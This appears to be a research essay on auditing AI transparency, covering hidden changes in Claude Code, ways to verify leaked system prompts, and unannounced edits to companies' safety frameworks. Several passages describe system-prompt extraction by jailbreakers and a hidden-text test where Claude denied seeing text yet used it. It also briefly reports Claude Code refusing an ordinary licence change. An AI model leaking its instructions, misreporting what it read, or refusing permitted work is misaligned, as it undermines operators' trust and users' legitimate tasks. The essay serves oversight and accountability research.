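Released software can reveal changes that the company's notes leave out. Claude Code can stop mid-task to ask the user a question. According to Alders, version 2.1.198, released on 1 July 2026, waited 60 seconds and then carried on without an answer. Claude could therefore make the decision while the user was away, which weakened a safeguard because the question gives the user a chance to stop a mistake.

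Anthropic did not mention the timer in its notes for that release or for the next one, which had 24 entries. A user filed a complaint at 02:54 UTC on 2 July, and 51 minutes later another user pointed out a setting that controlled the timer. On 3 July, Anthropic announced with version 2.1.200 that the questions would "no longer auto-continue by default", so anyone who relied on the changelog would have learned of the timer only then.

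Alders discloses that Claude did most of the analysis and advises readers to reproduce anything they want to rely on. Alders gives the commands that date the changelog entries, so readers can do this. Those dates can be later than the software's release. Tech Dev Notes lists version 2.1.200 at 03:51 UTC on 3 July, but the commit with its release notes is from 16:52, about 13 hours later. The package's timestamp is a better source for when users could first install a change.

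A second unannounced feature lasted about three months. In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, Thereallo (2026) found that the program could make barely visible changes to the punctuation of the line that gives Claude the date. It made them only if the user had connected it to a server other than Anthropic's. The changes encoded whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone and whether the server's address matched hidden lists of AI companies, resellers and other businesses.

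Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* traces the code to version 2.1.91, from about 3 April 2026. It reports that a second researcher, Adnane Khan, confirmed the code was in three later versions, and that Anthropic acknowledged it and removed it in version 2.1.197. The only line in that version's changelog was about the launch of Claude Sonnet 5. Thereallo and Agentpedia both think the code was likely meant to catch people who resold access to Claude or used its answers to train rival models. If so, it protected Anthropic's business at least as much as it guarded against harm.

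A standard cchistory run would have missed the marker because a program connected to Anthropic's own server produces an ordinary date. Thereallo's own computer would also have produced an ordinary date. Thereallo found the marker by reading the code, and published the file's hash and the date Anthropic digitally signed the file, 29 June 2026. The signature shows that the file came from Anthropic.

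### What the files leave out

A company can add instructions or checks on its servers that don't appear in the downloaded files. After the rule on malicious code changed, Claude Code still refused to switch one of Zechner's projects to a different open-source licence. Zechner found no instruction that explained the refusal and suspected a check on Anthropic's servers, though the model's training could also have caused it.

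Open-source tools have this problem too. Willison (2025), in *46 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, describes asking GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API in August 2025. The model answered correctly even when Willison supplied a system prompt that did not contain the date, so OpenAI was evidently adding its own text. Codex sends its requests to OpenAI's models, so even a complete copy of its public instructions might not include everything the model reads.

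Many changes in behaviour have causes other than prompts. After users complained in the spring of 2026 that Claude Code had become worse, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) identified three causes. The company had changed the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that discarded some of Claude's earlier reasoning, and edited the system prompt to make answers shorter. Someone comparing prompts could have found only the last.

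Two people with the same version may also have different features. Developers often ship new code behind a feature flag, a switch they can turn on for some users without a new release. marckrenn's *claude-code-changelog* tracks Claude Code's flags alongside its prompts. A flag's name can reveal that Anthropic is preparing something, but a researcher who finds a new safety instruction behind a flag does not know how many users have it.

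Some released code is not in use. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the leaked source of Claude Code contained an unreleased background agent called Kairos. A safety rule written for such a feature would appear in the release but have no effect until Anthropic turned the feature on. Companies also sometimes leave old instructions in a package after they stop using them. A recorded request is the best evidence that a particular passage is in use, though only for the account and settings that produced it.

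A company may also post its prompts late or not at all. In July 2025 xAI changed Grok's instructions after the chatbot had searched for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. The new text required answers to "stem from your independent analysis". xAI posted it to its repository, along with an instruction that Grok should not trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later added "even when asked" to the second instruction. The repository shows the exact wording of such edits and the order in which xAI posted them.

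A few days earlier, however, xAI had blamed antisemitic posts by Grok on a set of instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison looked for the line in the repository's history and could not find it, so Grok had been running with an instruction that never appeared in the public record. Willison called xAI's manual updating "clearly not adequate" and recommended that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

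## Checking whether a leaked system prompt is genuine and complete

Outsiders regularly get chatbots and coding tools to repeat their hidden instructions, and volunteers collect the results in public repositories. Few companies publish their system prompts, so for most products a leaked copy is the only evidence of the wording.

A leaked prompt comes without a signature or an official date. The model may have invented part of it, because a language model can write plausible rules it never received. Passages may be missing because the model stopped early or the collector left out the tool descriptions. A collector may also have filled gaps in a new capture with text from an old one. The file's date may be the day someone posted it, which can be much later than the capture.

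A leaked prompt can also be genuine but belong to another product. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of its page for the model, has three prompts for the Claude apps, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November. All three forbid help with exploits, but Claude Code's rule is looser. A leaked prompt titled only "Claude Opus 5" that allows security testing may therefore be a real Claude Code prompt rather than evidence that Anthropic loosened the rule in the app.

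Some instructions reach the model only later in a conversation. The published Opus 5 prompt lists six reminders, including one called "cyber_warning", that Anthropic may send when a classifier flags something, but it doesn't give their wording. Someone who captured the prompt at the start of a chat would miss these reminders.

### Repeating the capture

The simplest check is to extract the prompt again in a new conversation. A model picks its words partly at random, so rules it makes up tend to change between conversations, while text it copies from its instructions should stay almost the same. Maintainers of the collections told Lin and colleagues that they run this check and also assess whether each prompt is internally consistent and plausible for its product. Lin and colleagues relied on the maintainers' checks and extracted no prompts themselves.

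Extracting the prompt several times and comparing the results is a good way to find text the model invented, but it can miss omissions because a model can leave out the same section every time. A model could also consistently repeat the wrong prompt. Anthropic's published prompts go back to July 2024, so a newer model may have been trained on older ones and might recite one of them.

Two accurate captures can also differ. The unpublished instructions described in Claude Fable 5.1's replies to Willison include blocks for memory, past chats, web search and file creation, whose presence depends on which features are enabled for the session. Anyone who repeats a capture should therefore use the same account and settings, and record them.

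The model's own answer about whether a passage is in its instructions is much weaker evidence. *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes an experiment by a hacker who posts as Pliny the Liberator. Pliny put the words "I like turtles" into a hidden part of a message to Claude. Claude replied twice that the message was blank, but when Pliny asked it to guess an animal that Pliny liked, it answered "turtle".

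### Agreement between collections

If two people captured the same prompt independently, their copies should largely match. Lin and colleagues used this idea to check their sample of 88 prompts, which came from six collections. For each prompt, they searched the other five collections for the same product and calculated the Sørensen–Dice overlap:

overlap = 2 × matching characters ÷ (characters in the first text + characters in the second text)

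The overlap score ranges from zero for texts with nothing in common to 100 per cent for identical texts. Suppose one collector saves a prompt of 1,000 characters and another saves the same prompt plus 2,000 characters of tool descriptions. Their overlap is 2 × 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 3,000), or 50 per cent, even though the second file contains everything in the first.

Fifty of the 88 prompts had a match in another collection. Of those, 22 had an overlap above 70 per cent, including 12 above 90 per cent and 8 at 99 per cent or more. Lin and colleagues write that they "confirmed high overlap" between collections, but only a quarter of the 88 prompts had high overlap if the threshold is 70 per cent. They also kept the best score for each prompt, so a prompt that matched one file well and three others badly would count as a good match.

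However, a low score is weak evidence of forgery. Lin and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose prompt has about 102,000 characters in their sample and 237,000 in a collection that includes full tool descriptions. Even if the longer file contained every character of the shorter one, the score could not exceed 60 per cent. GPT-5 scored 26.1 per cent because the two captures came from different dates and had different tools. In a few cases the closest match was a different model's prompt, as when Grok-1's was compared with Grok-2's.

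High scores have a different problem, because collections may copy one another. Lin and colleagues call the collections "independently maintained", but two maintainers can run separate repositories and still take a file from the same post. Eight nearly identical pairs could therefore be copies rather than successful replications. Two files probably come from one capture if they contain the same typing error, or the same time of day in a line that the product fills in when a chat starts.

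*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) covers a larger set of 407 prompts from 62 companies and other developers, merged from four collections between 17 June and 11 July 2026. Lin and colleagues also used prompts from three of those collections, so the two studies are not independent.

To find duplicates, Patsakis and colleagues listed every run of five consecutive words in each file. They then calculated the Jaccard similarity of each pair of files, which is the number of runs the two files share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. They treated a score of 0.85 or more as a probable duplicate, but had to add a check on the model names in the file titles because two Anthropic prompts from the same day, one for an Opus model and one for a Sonnet model, could score 0.97. A near-perfect match may therefore not show that two files belong to the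 same model.

The search found 29 groups of duplicates, covering 66 files. The other 341 files had no duplicate in another collection, so this test cannot support or undermine most leaks.

### Comparing a leak with the published prompt

A published prompt is a better standard, where one exists. Because leaked files are usually much longer, Patsakis and colleagues compared them using containment, the share of the published text's five-word sequences that appear word for word in the leaked text:

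containment = published sequences also found in the leak ÷ all published sequences

The invented eight-word rule "Claude does not give doses for illegal drugs" has four five-word sequences. If a leaked file has "substances" instead of "drugs", the first three sequences still match and containment is 75 per cent. But if it has "provide" instead of "give", containment is zero, because all four sequences include that word. Extra text in the leaked file does not change the score.

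Thirty-one of the 407 files were prompts that Anthropic had published. Patsakis and colleagues used them to form five pairs, each matching a published text with a leaked one for the same model.

| Model | Published words | Leaked words | Leaked ÷ published | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 6.5 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 5.0 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 5.8 | 76% |
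| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 7.4 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 8.1 | 38% |

The leaked texts were on average 6.6 times longer than the published prompts. For four of the five models, they contained most of the published prompt, which is good evidence that those leaks are at least partly genuine. This overlap doesn't prove that the rest is genuine, since a forger could paste in Anthropic's published text and invent everything around it. A model could also reproduce published text from its training data.

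The scores are also hard to translate into an amount of missing text, because one changed word in a long document breaks five sequences. The 76 per cent for Opus 4.7 could mean that about a quarter of the published prompt is missing, or that only one word in 21 is different. For Sonnet 4.6, 38 per cent could mean that most of the prompt is missing, or that about one word in eight is different. A diff would show which is closer. Patsakis and colleagues flag the Sonnet 4.6 pair as an outlier but don't explain it. The pair with the lowest containment also has the highest length ratio, so a very long leak can still lack much of the published text.

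Published prompts can also confirm a particular edit seen in leaked ones. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares leaked prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In the newer prompt, Anthropic had removed a paragraph telling Claude never to thank people merely for reaching out or ask them to keep talking. Willison's comparison of the published prompts shows the same deletion, so the evidence for this change doesn't depend on the leak.

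Breunig also found an edit that has no published counterpart. The leaked Fable 5 prompt lists financial details such as income and debts as sensitive information. The Fable 5.1 version adds exceptions that allow Claude to store a user's rent, bills and savings goals. This could matter a good deal for privacy, but a researcher would need another capture of the prompt or a test of what Claude remembers to check it.

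Reading the published prompt first also helps avoid mistaking public text for a leaked secret. 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) reported on a leak of more than 275,000 characters, about ten times the length of the published prompt. The article's leading example of an exposed secret was a rule against drawing Sonic the Hedgehog, but Willison quoted that rule from Anthropic's published prompt on the same day.

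### Where the extra text comes from

Patsakis and colleagues also sorted the prompts' content by topic, using software that assigned each paragraph to a single category based on its keywords. In the five published Claude prompts, safety policy made up 34.5 per cent of the words on average and tool instructions made up 17.1 per cent. In the leaked versions, the shares were 8.9 per cent for safety policy and 57.2 per cent for tool instructions.

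The leaked prompts had more safety text than the published ones, even though it made up a lower percentage of the total. Multiplying the shares by the average lengths gives roughly 1,060 words of safety policy in a published prompt and 1,800 in a leaked one. Tool instructions increase far more, from about 530 words to 11,600, and account for nearly two-thirds of the additional text.

These figures are approximate. Patsakis and colleagues checked the software's labels on 48 paragraphs and found 35 correct (73 per cent), including four of the six for safety policy. They scored this check automatically, without independent human coders. The software also assigns each paragraph to a single category, even if it covers two subjects, so a safeguard inside a tool description, such as an instruction to ask before deleting a file, may count as tool text.

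The same problem affects the most striking result for the whole collection. Patsakis and colleagues counted 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL". Of these, 639 concerned tool use and 56 harmful content, a ratio of about 11 to 1. But another 478 concerned file editing and code safety, a category that includes rules meant to prevent damage to a user's work. The counts support the study's conclusion that leaked prompts resemble configuration files more than statements of values. They are weaker evidence of how much of a prompt serves as a safeguard, because that depends on whether rules about tools count as safeguards.

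### Dating a prompt from its contents

A prompt often contains clues to its date. Anthropic's published versions have a placeholder for the current date and time, which the app fills in when a conversation takes place, so a prompt captured from a real conversation should contain an actual date. If a leaked file still has the placeholder, someone probably copied at least that passage from Anthropic's website.

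The products and rules that a prompt mentions are another clue. The three published versions of the Opus 5 prompt differ in ways that would help to place an undated leak:

| Published version | Newest Fable model named | Section on children's medicine | Extra safety measures listed for Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2026 | Fable 5 | No | Biology, cybersecurity, LLM R&D |
| 30 October 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Yes | Biology, cybersecurity, LLM R&D |
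| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | Yes | Biology, cybersecurity |

A leaked Opus 5 prompt that named Fable 5.2 but lacked the section on children's medicine would match none of these. It might be incomplete, or a collector might have combined two captures. It might also be genuine, because Anthropic runs some chats on versions it does not publish.

Internal clues establish a prompt's earliest possible date more reliably than its latest. A prompt that names Fable 5.2 must date from around that model's launch or later, unless someone altered it. But a company can keep an outdated product list for months, so a prompt that names only Fable 5 could still have been in use after September.

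It also helps to check texts other than the two being compared. The leaked Fable 5.1 prompt had gained a rule against saying "genuinely" or "honestly", but the same rule is in the published Opus 5 prompt from 24 July, more than five weeks before Fable 5.1 came out, so Anthropic may have carried it over. Breunig, who noticed the addition, suggested instead that Anthropic had found the habit hard to train out of the new model or had noticed it too late.

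### Why leaked prompts seem to change so much

Researchers who have several leaked versions of a prompt can put them in order and measure how much the text changes from one to the next. Patsakis and colleagues did this for leaked Claude prompts from Pliny's collection and found an average of 15,049 words added or removed per step. The average was 1,319 for the 12 prompts that Anthropic published for its Sonnet models and 1,424 for the published Opus series. If the leaks were a reliable history of the product, Anthropic would be changing more than ten times as much text per step as it does in its published prompts.

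Part of the difference must come from length, because the leaked prompts in the five pairs were 6.6 times longer than the published ones. If the unpublished text changed at the same rate as the published text, a step in the leaked series would involve about 8,700 words. On that rough assumption, length accounts for more than half of the 15,049 words.

The steps may also cover different periods. Anthropic's index of published prompts lists separate Sonnet 4 entries for 31 July and 5 August 2025. Small revisions like these lower the average for the published series. A collector who saved one prompt per model would combine several revisions into one larger step.

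Real edits are hard to separate from noise in the largest change in the leaked series, between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, where 16,946 words appeared and 9,959 disappeared. About 70 per cent of the older leaked prompt's 14,190 words were no longer in their old place. At least 7,100 of the missing words must have come from outside the published prompt, which had only 2,819 words. Some of the difference may come from sections appearing in a different order, because this kind of comparison usually counts a moved passage as both a deletion and an addition. Anthropic may also have rewritten its tool descriptions for the new model, since 61 per cent of the added words were about tools.

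Differences in what collectors save could also produce such a large step. Lin and colleagues describe two captures of the Opus 4.6 prompt that differ by 135,000 characters, or over 20,000 words at a typical six characters per word. That is more than the average step between versions in the leaked series, even though both captures are for the same model. If a collector started saving full tool descriptions between one version and the next, a researcher could mistake the added text for a major rewrite by Anthropic.

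The other companies' leaks suggest that the problem of enormous changes depends on the product. The leaked ChatGPT series changed by an average of 9,632 words per step, but the Grok series changed by only 1,940, not far above the average for Anthropic's published prompts.

Patsakis and colleagues treat the leaked series as evidence of "instability in the leak record" rather than changes in the product. This is a sensible default, but it probably dismisses some real edits to tool instructions. To estimate the noise, someone would need to capture the same version several times under the same settings and measure how much the copies differ. Only differences between versions well above that level would need an explanation.

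### Counting protective instructions

Lin and colleagues used leaked prompts to study whether companies are giving their products more instructions that protect users. They divided these instructions into eight areas, including privacy, truthfulness, harm prevention and the handling of unsafe requests. An instruction never to suggest harmful commands would count as protective, while an instruction to deny being an AI would count as problematic. They left out instructions that a product needs to function.

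Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed labels for passages in each prompt, usually single sentences. Six trained annotators then accepted, rejected or added labels, and three experts made the final decisions. A passage counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed, because a wrong accusation could damage a product's reputation. This process produced 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones, attached to 1,818 passages. The abstract gives a different total of 3,249 instructions, and the paper does not explain the difference.

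Almost every product had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 of the 88 had them in all eight areas. Thirty-four had at least one problematic instruction. Among the main chatbots, the number of protective labels rose over time, from 26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 81 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 25 to 83 for OpenAI's models, and from 5 to 21 for Grok. Grok's problematic labels rose from 4 in Grok-1 to 6 in Grok-2, then fell to none in Grok-4 before returning to 2 in Grok-4.2.

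Some of this increase may come from longer prompts. Across all products, the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to more than 30,000 by the end of 2025, while the average number of protective labels rose from 15.0 to 38.4. Labels per thousand characters therefore fell from about 1.7 to less than 1.3. If later captures were also more complete than earlier ones, the count could rise even if the company changed nothing. The published prompts would be a better basis for the Claude trend, since Anthropic decides what they include.

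The company ranking could also depend on the labeller. Anthropic came first, with an average of 62.3 protective labels per product, and its own model, Claude, proposed the initial labels. Claude's instructions included the name of the company behind each prompt. Human reviewers checked every proposal, but they were probably better at rejecting bad labels than at noticing ones Claude had missed. Repeating the first round with another company's model and hiding the company names would show whether this affected the ranking.

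Even an accurate count of protective instructions would not show that a product had become safer. Companies often add a rule because the model has a problem. Breunig found a new instruction in the Fable 5.1 leak for Claude not to tell people that self-harm works or helps them. This raises the count, but Anthropic may have needed the instruction because training had not fully removed the behaviour. A model that avoided the behaviour without being told would have a lower count.

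The count also gives every sentence the same weight. Lin and colleagues found that some coding tools and agents had instructions to carry out planned actions without asking the user first. One such line could matter more than a dozen sentences about tone and honesty. And a model may not follow its system prompt, so the trend can't support a claim about safety without tests of the model's behaviour.

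### The Fable 5.2 leak

Pliny posted what was described as the complete prompt for Claude Fable 5.2 on the day the model was released in November 2026. According to 凤凰网, the file had 953,659 characters, while Anthropic's published prompt for the model had 31,881. The site concluded that Anthropic had published less than 3.4 per cent of the real instructions.

That conclusion holds only if both texts come from the same product. Anthropic's published prompts cover only claude.ai and the Claude iPhone and Android apps, while 凤凰网 reports that Pliny got the leaked text from Claude Code.

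The file's contents suggest that even this label may be wrong or incomplete. The file reportedly includes instructions for calling restaurants, refilling prescriptions and finding login codes in Gmail, none of which a programmer's tool obviously needs. It also describes what Claude should do when a user connects a folder on a computer. This sounds more like Claude Cowork, which Anthropic describes as a desktop app for office work by non-developers. The file might come from Cowork or from a desktop program that combines several products. Either way, the comparison is probably weak evidence of how much of the phone app's prompt Anthropic withholds.

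Most of the file is also material that a system prompt may not include in every conversation. About 330,000 characters describe 128 tools, and another 428,000 are manuals for 44 "skills", such as filling in an expense claim. Together these make up four-fifths of the file. At a typical four characters per token, the whole file would take up about 240,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of what the model can read at once. Loading all of that for someone who wants help with a poem would be wasteful, and Claude normally opens a skill's manual only when a task calls for it.

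The remaining 196,000 characters cover general behaviour, memory and safety. They are the best part to compare with the published prompt, though they are still about six times its length. A researcher could calculate how much of the published text they contain, then sort the rest by the product or feature it applies to. Whatever remained would be a fairer estimate of what Anthropic leaves out.

If Pliny captured the leaked prompts from different products, much of the apparent growth between them could reflect that difference. 凤凰网 compares the file with a leaked Fable 5 prompt of about 120,000 characters from five months earlier and describes an almost eightfold increase. The number of tools in the leaks rose from 18 for Fable 5 to 46 for Fable 5.1 and then 128. The published prompt grew by only about a fifth between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

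The leak could still be valuable evidence about safeguards. Its rules reportedly block commands that delete files unless the user approves them, and require Claude to refuse to transfer money or enter real passwords even with the user's permission. They also require Claude to ignore any message claiming that Anthropic has lifted its restrictions. The published Opus 5 prompt has a very similar rule about such messages, which makes this part of the leak more credible. Confirming the other rules would require another capture or a test in the product.

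凤凰网 reports that, according to line 119 of the file, Anthropic deliberately used training to weaken the model's ability to optimize kernels, the small programs that run AI calculations on specialized chips. Fable 5.2 and the restricted model Mythos 5.2 share the same weights, so the limit would apply to both. Anthropic could have replaced a filter on Fable with this trained limit, which might explain why the November prompt for Opus 5 no longer lists "LLM R&D" among the measures that apply only to Fable.

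That explanation is speculative. A researcher should first check whether the passage is in the published Fable 5.2 prompt, since the site had mistaken a published rule for a secret in September. If it is, Anthropic has acknowledged the limit and the leak adds nothing. Otherwise, the claim rests on one capture from a product whose identity is uncertain, and comparing Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1 on kernel tasks would test it better than rereading the prompt.

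## Deciding which edits to a safety framework matter and which were announced

Companies publish their safety frameworks themselves, so a researcher with two dated versions rarely needs to check whether the text is genuine. Sorting the edits is harder, because a diff of a rewritten policy can show hundreds of them and marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted promise. The researcher has to decide which edits change what the company must do, then check whether the company announced them.

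Zhu wrote rules for deciding which changes are material and which were announced, then applied them to twelve pairs of consecutive document versions from seven companies. The result is the silent revision rate, the share of material changes that a company's own account of the revision does not identify.

### Splitting a policy into commitments

Zhu counts commitments rather than sentences or pages. A commitment is a statement that the company will do something, may do it or already does it. Commitments include conditional promises, such as a promise to add safeguards if a model passes a certain test, but not definitions, descriptions of risks or reports of past tests. Zhu counts a practice described in the present tense as a firm promise because policies often state standing commitments that way.

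For every commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer version that governs the same subject, even if the company had moved or renumbered it. Zhu then classified each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or in a section of non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted commitments that exist only in the newer version as additions. If a company made one part of a commitment stricter and another part looser, Zhu recorded it as weakened and flagged it as mixed.

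An edit is material if it changes at least one of six things. Suppose a company promises that before each release it will have outside experts test the model for help with biological and chemical weapons, publish the results, and withhold the model if it scores above 50 per cent. The company could weaken this invented promise along any of the six dimensions:

| Dimension | Weaker version |
|---|---|
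| Scope | The experts test only for biological weapons |
| Threshold or trigger | The company withholds the model only above 70 per cent |
| Actor | The company's own staff run the test |
| Strength of obligation | "We will" becomes "we aim to" |
| Disclosure | The company sends the results to a regulator instead of publishing them |
| Consequence | The company adds a filter instead of withholding the model |

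Zhu ranks the strength of an obligation by its verb. "Must" and "will" are the strongest, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". An edit that moves the verb down a level weakens the commitment, but replacing "will" with "must" doesn't change its strength because both are on the same level.

Deleting an item from a list counts as a material change if "including" introduces the list, but not if "such as" does. For example, if a company promises to test for risks "including" cyberattacks and later drops cyberattacks from the list, the change is material because the list defined what the promise covered. This rule makes the coding more consistent, but the policy's writers may not have chosen between the two phrases so carefully.

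### Comparing the changes with the company's account

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. The account can be a changelog, a table of versions, an announcement or a redline, which is a marked-up copy showing every edit. Posts that employees write in a personal capacity don't count. One such post about Anthropic's February 2026 revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a move away from "hard commitments", but Anthropic gets no credit for it.

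A change is announced if the account identifies it and its direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the change or its direction. It is silent if the account names neither the commitment nor its group. Microsoft partly announced one change in its 2026 changelog. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. In the changelog, Microsoft mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but does not say that the discussions could become half as frequent.

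Zhu calculates the rate in two ways, depending on how partly announced changes count:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. Zhu found 27 material changes from version 3.0. In its changelog, the company announced 14 of them, partly announced 10 and omitted 3.

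strict rate = (3 + 10) ÷ 27 = 0.48

lenient rate = 3 ÷ 27 = 0.11

Google DeepMind therefore failed to fully disclose about half of its changes, though it mentioned about nine in ten. Anyone who quotes a silent revision rate should say whether it includes partly disclosed changes.

### How much companies leave out

Eight of the twelve version pairs came with an account that Zhu could check.

| Version pair | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
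|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
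| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Of the 392 material changes, 252 were silent on the strict reading and 118 on the lenient reading. For the 134 that were silent only on the strict reading, the company named the general area of the change but not the change itself.

These totals leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for them. The revisions contained 88 material changes. If those changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43 per cent. The totals also leave out five Anthropic revisions that came with redlines, for which Zhu sets the rate at zero because a redline shows every edit.

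Longer accounts were not reliably more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had 14,274 words by Zhu's count, but two-thirds of the changes were silent on the strict reading. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 had the lowest rate of silent changes, and Microsoft's 291-word account had the highest. The number of separate items in an account was a better guide to its completeness than its length, although eight pairs are too few to establish either pattern.

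A detailed changelog can still omit changes. OpenAI's changelog for version 2 of its Preparedness Framework had twelve numbered items. In one, OpenAI disclosed that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones, which is a substantial loosening. But the list omitted that OpenAI had dropped its commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access", leaving only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation.

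Zhu also traced one redlined revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, to test the assumption that redlines leave nothing out. On its version-history page, Anthropic (2026) described two updates, said that neither would "significantly change the substance of the policy", and said the remaining edits were for "style and clarity". Zhu found five material changes, including four weakenings, and the redline marks all five. Without it, readers would have had only vague notice of one change and no notice of another, which concerned when a public risk report must cover an internal model. Even the redline doesn't show whether those two changes made the policy stricter or looser.

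### Whether companies hide the changes that weaken a policy

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. This figure counts mixed changes as weakened, but the share is still 70 per cent without them.

Additions affect the 75 per cent figure more. Zhu excludes 173 new commitments, and counting them all as strengthenings would lower the share of weakenings to 48 per cent. That would be too generous, because a new commitment may replace a stricter one that the company removed. Still, the 75 per cent figure covers only changes to existing commitments, so it does not show that the frameworks as a whole became weaker.

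Companies left weakenings and strengthenings out of their accounts entirely at about the same rate, but they were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention. On the lenient reading, 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings counted as unannounced, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gap was wider on the strict reading, with 70 per cent of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52 per cent of strengthenings (28 of 54) counted as unannounced.

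Much of the strict gap also comes from Google DeepMind, which did not fully announce any of the 23 weakenings in its two revisions but did announce 11 of the 17 strengthenings. Without those revisions, the gap between weakenings and strengthenings shrinks from 18 percentage points to 6.

Zhu reports that a gap as large as the full one would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.022), but that test treats every change as independent. Changes in the same revision share a changelog and probably its writers, so they tend to be disclosed or omitted together. The pattern holds in seven of the eight pairs, and a result at least that lopsided would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time if each pair were equally likely to go either way. But four of the pairs had four strengthenings or fewer, so coding one row differently could reverse the result for some of them.

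### Three changes side by side

The three changes below show how differently companies can disclose a loosened commitment.

| Framework | Earlier text | Later text | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", if Anthropic has a clear lead | Announced |
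| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Partly announced: definitions "sharpened" |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Announced in the same words |

The first pair comes from version 2.2 (2025) and version 3.0 (2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model needed the security protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and they were not yet in place. ASL-3 protections are for models that could, for example, help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

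In version 3.0, Anthropic separated the measures it would take regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has to match them. The promise doesn't require a delay if a competitor has a similar model and weak safeguards.

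Comparing only the two quoted sentences would exaggerate the change, because a footnote in version 2.2 already said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Version 3.0 made this idea central to the policy.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", and Zhu counts the loss of the pause as announced. In version 2.2, Anthropic had also promised to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Its only entry was cyber operations, which included finding unknown software flaws and building complex malware. Version 3.0 has no such list, and its table of capability thresholds has no row for cyber operations. The announcement doesn't mention this loss, which concerns the same kind of risk as the security engineer's request for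 an exploit. The loss does not show that Anthropic stopped testing for hacking skills, and the company's filters on Claude Fable 5 suggest that it still took them seriously.

Anthropic had also promised in version 2.2 to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The two-sentence changelog entry for version 3.0 calls it a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. Anthropic's version-history page offers redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite might have been mostly crossed-out text, so a list of the dropped and altered commitments would probably have been more useful.

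Google DeepMind edited its threshold for when an AI system speeds up AI research enough to require stronger protections. Removing "2x" made the threshold vaguer, but the number was only an example, and under Zhu's rules, changes to examples are usually not material. The edit also removed the 2020 to 2024 baseline, which is a better reason to call it material.

Another edit in the same definition may matter more. The old text covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while the new text covers only one that "has been used" this way. Under a literal reading, a model now reaches the threshold only after someone has used it for this purpose. Zhu discusses only the missing number in the note on the change.

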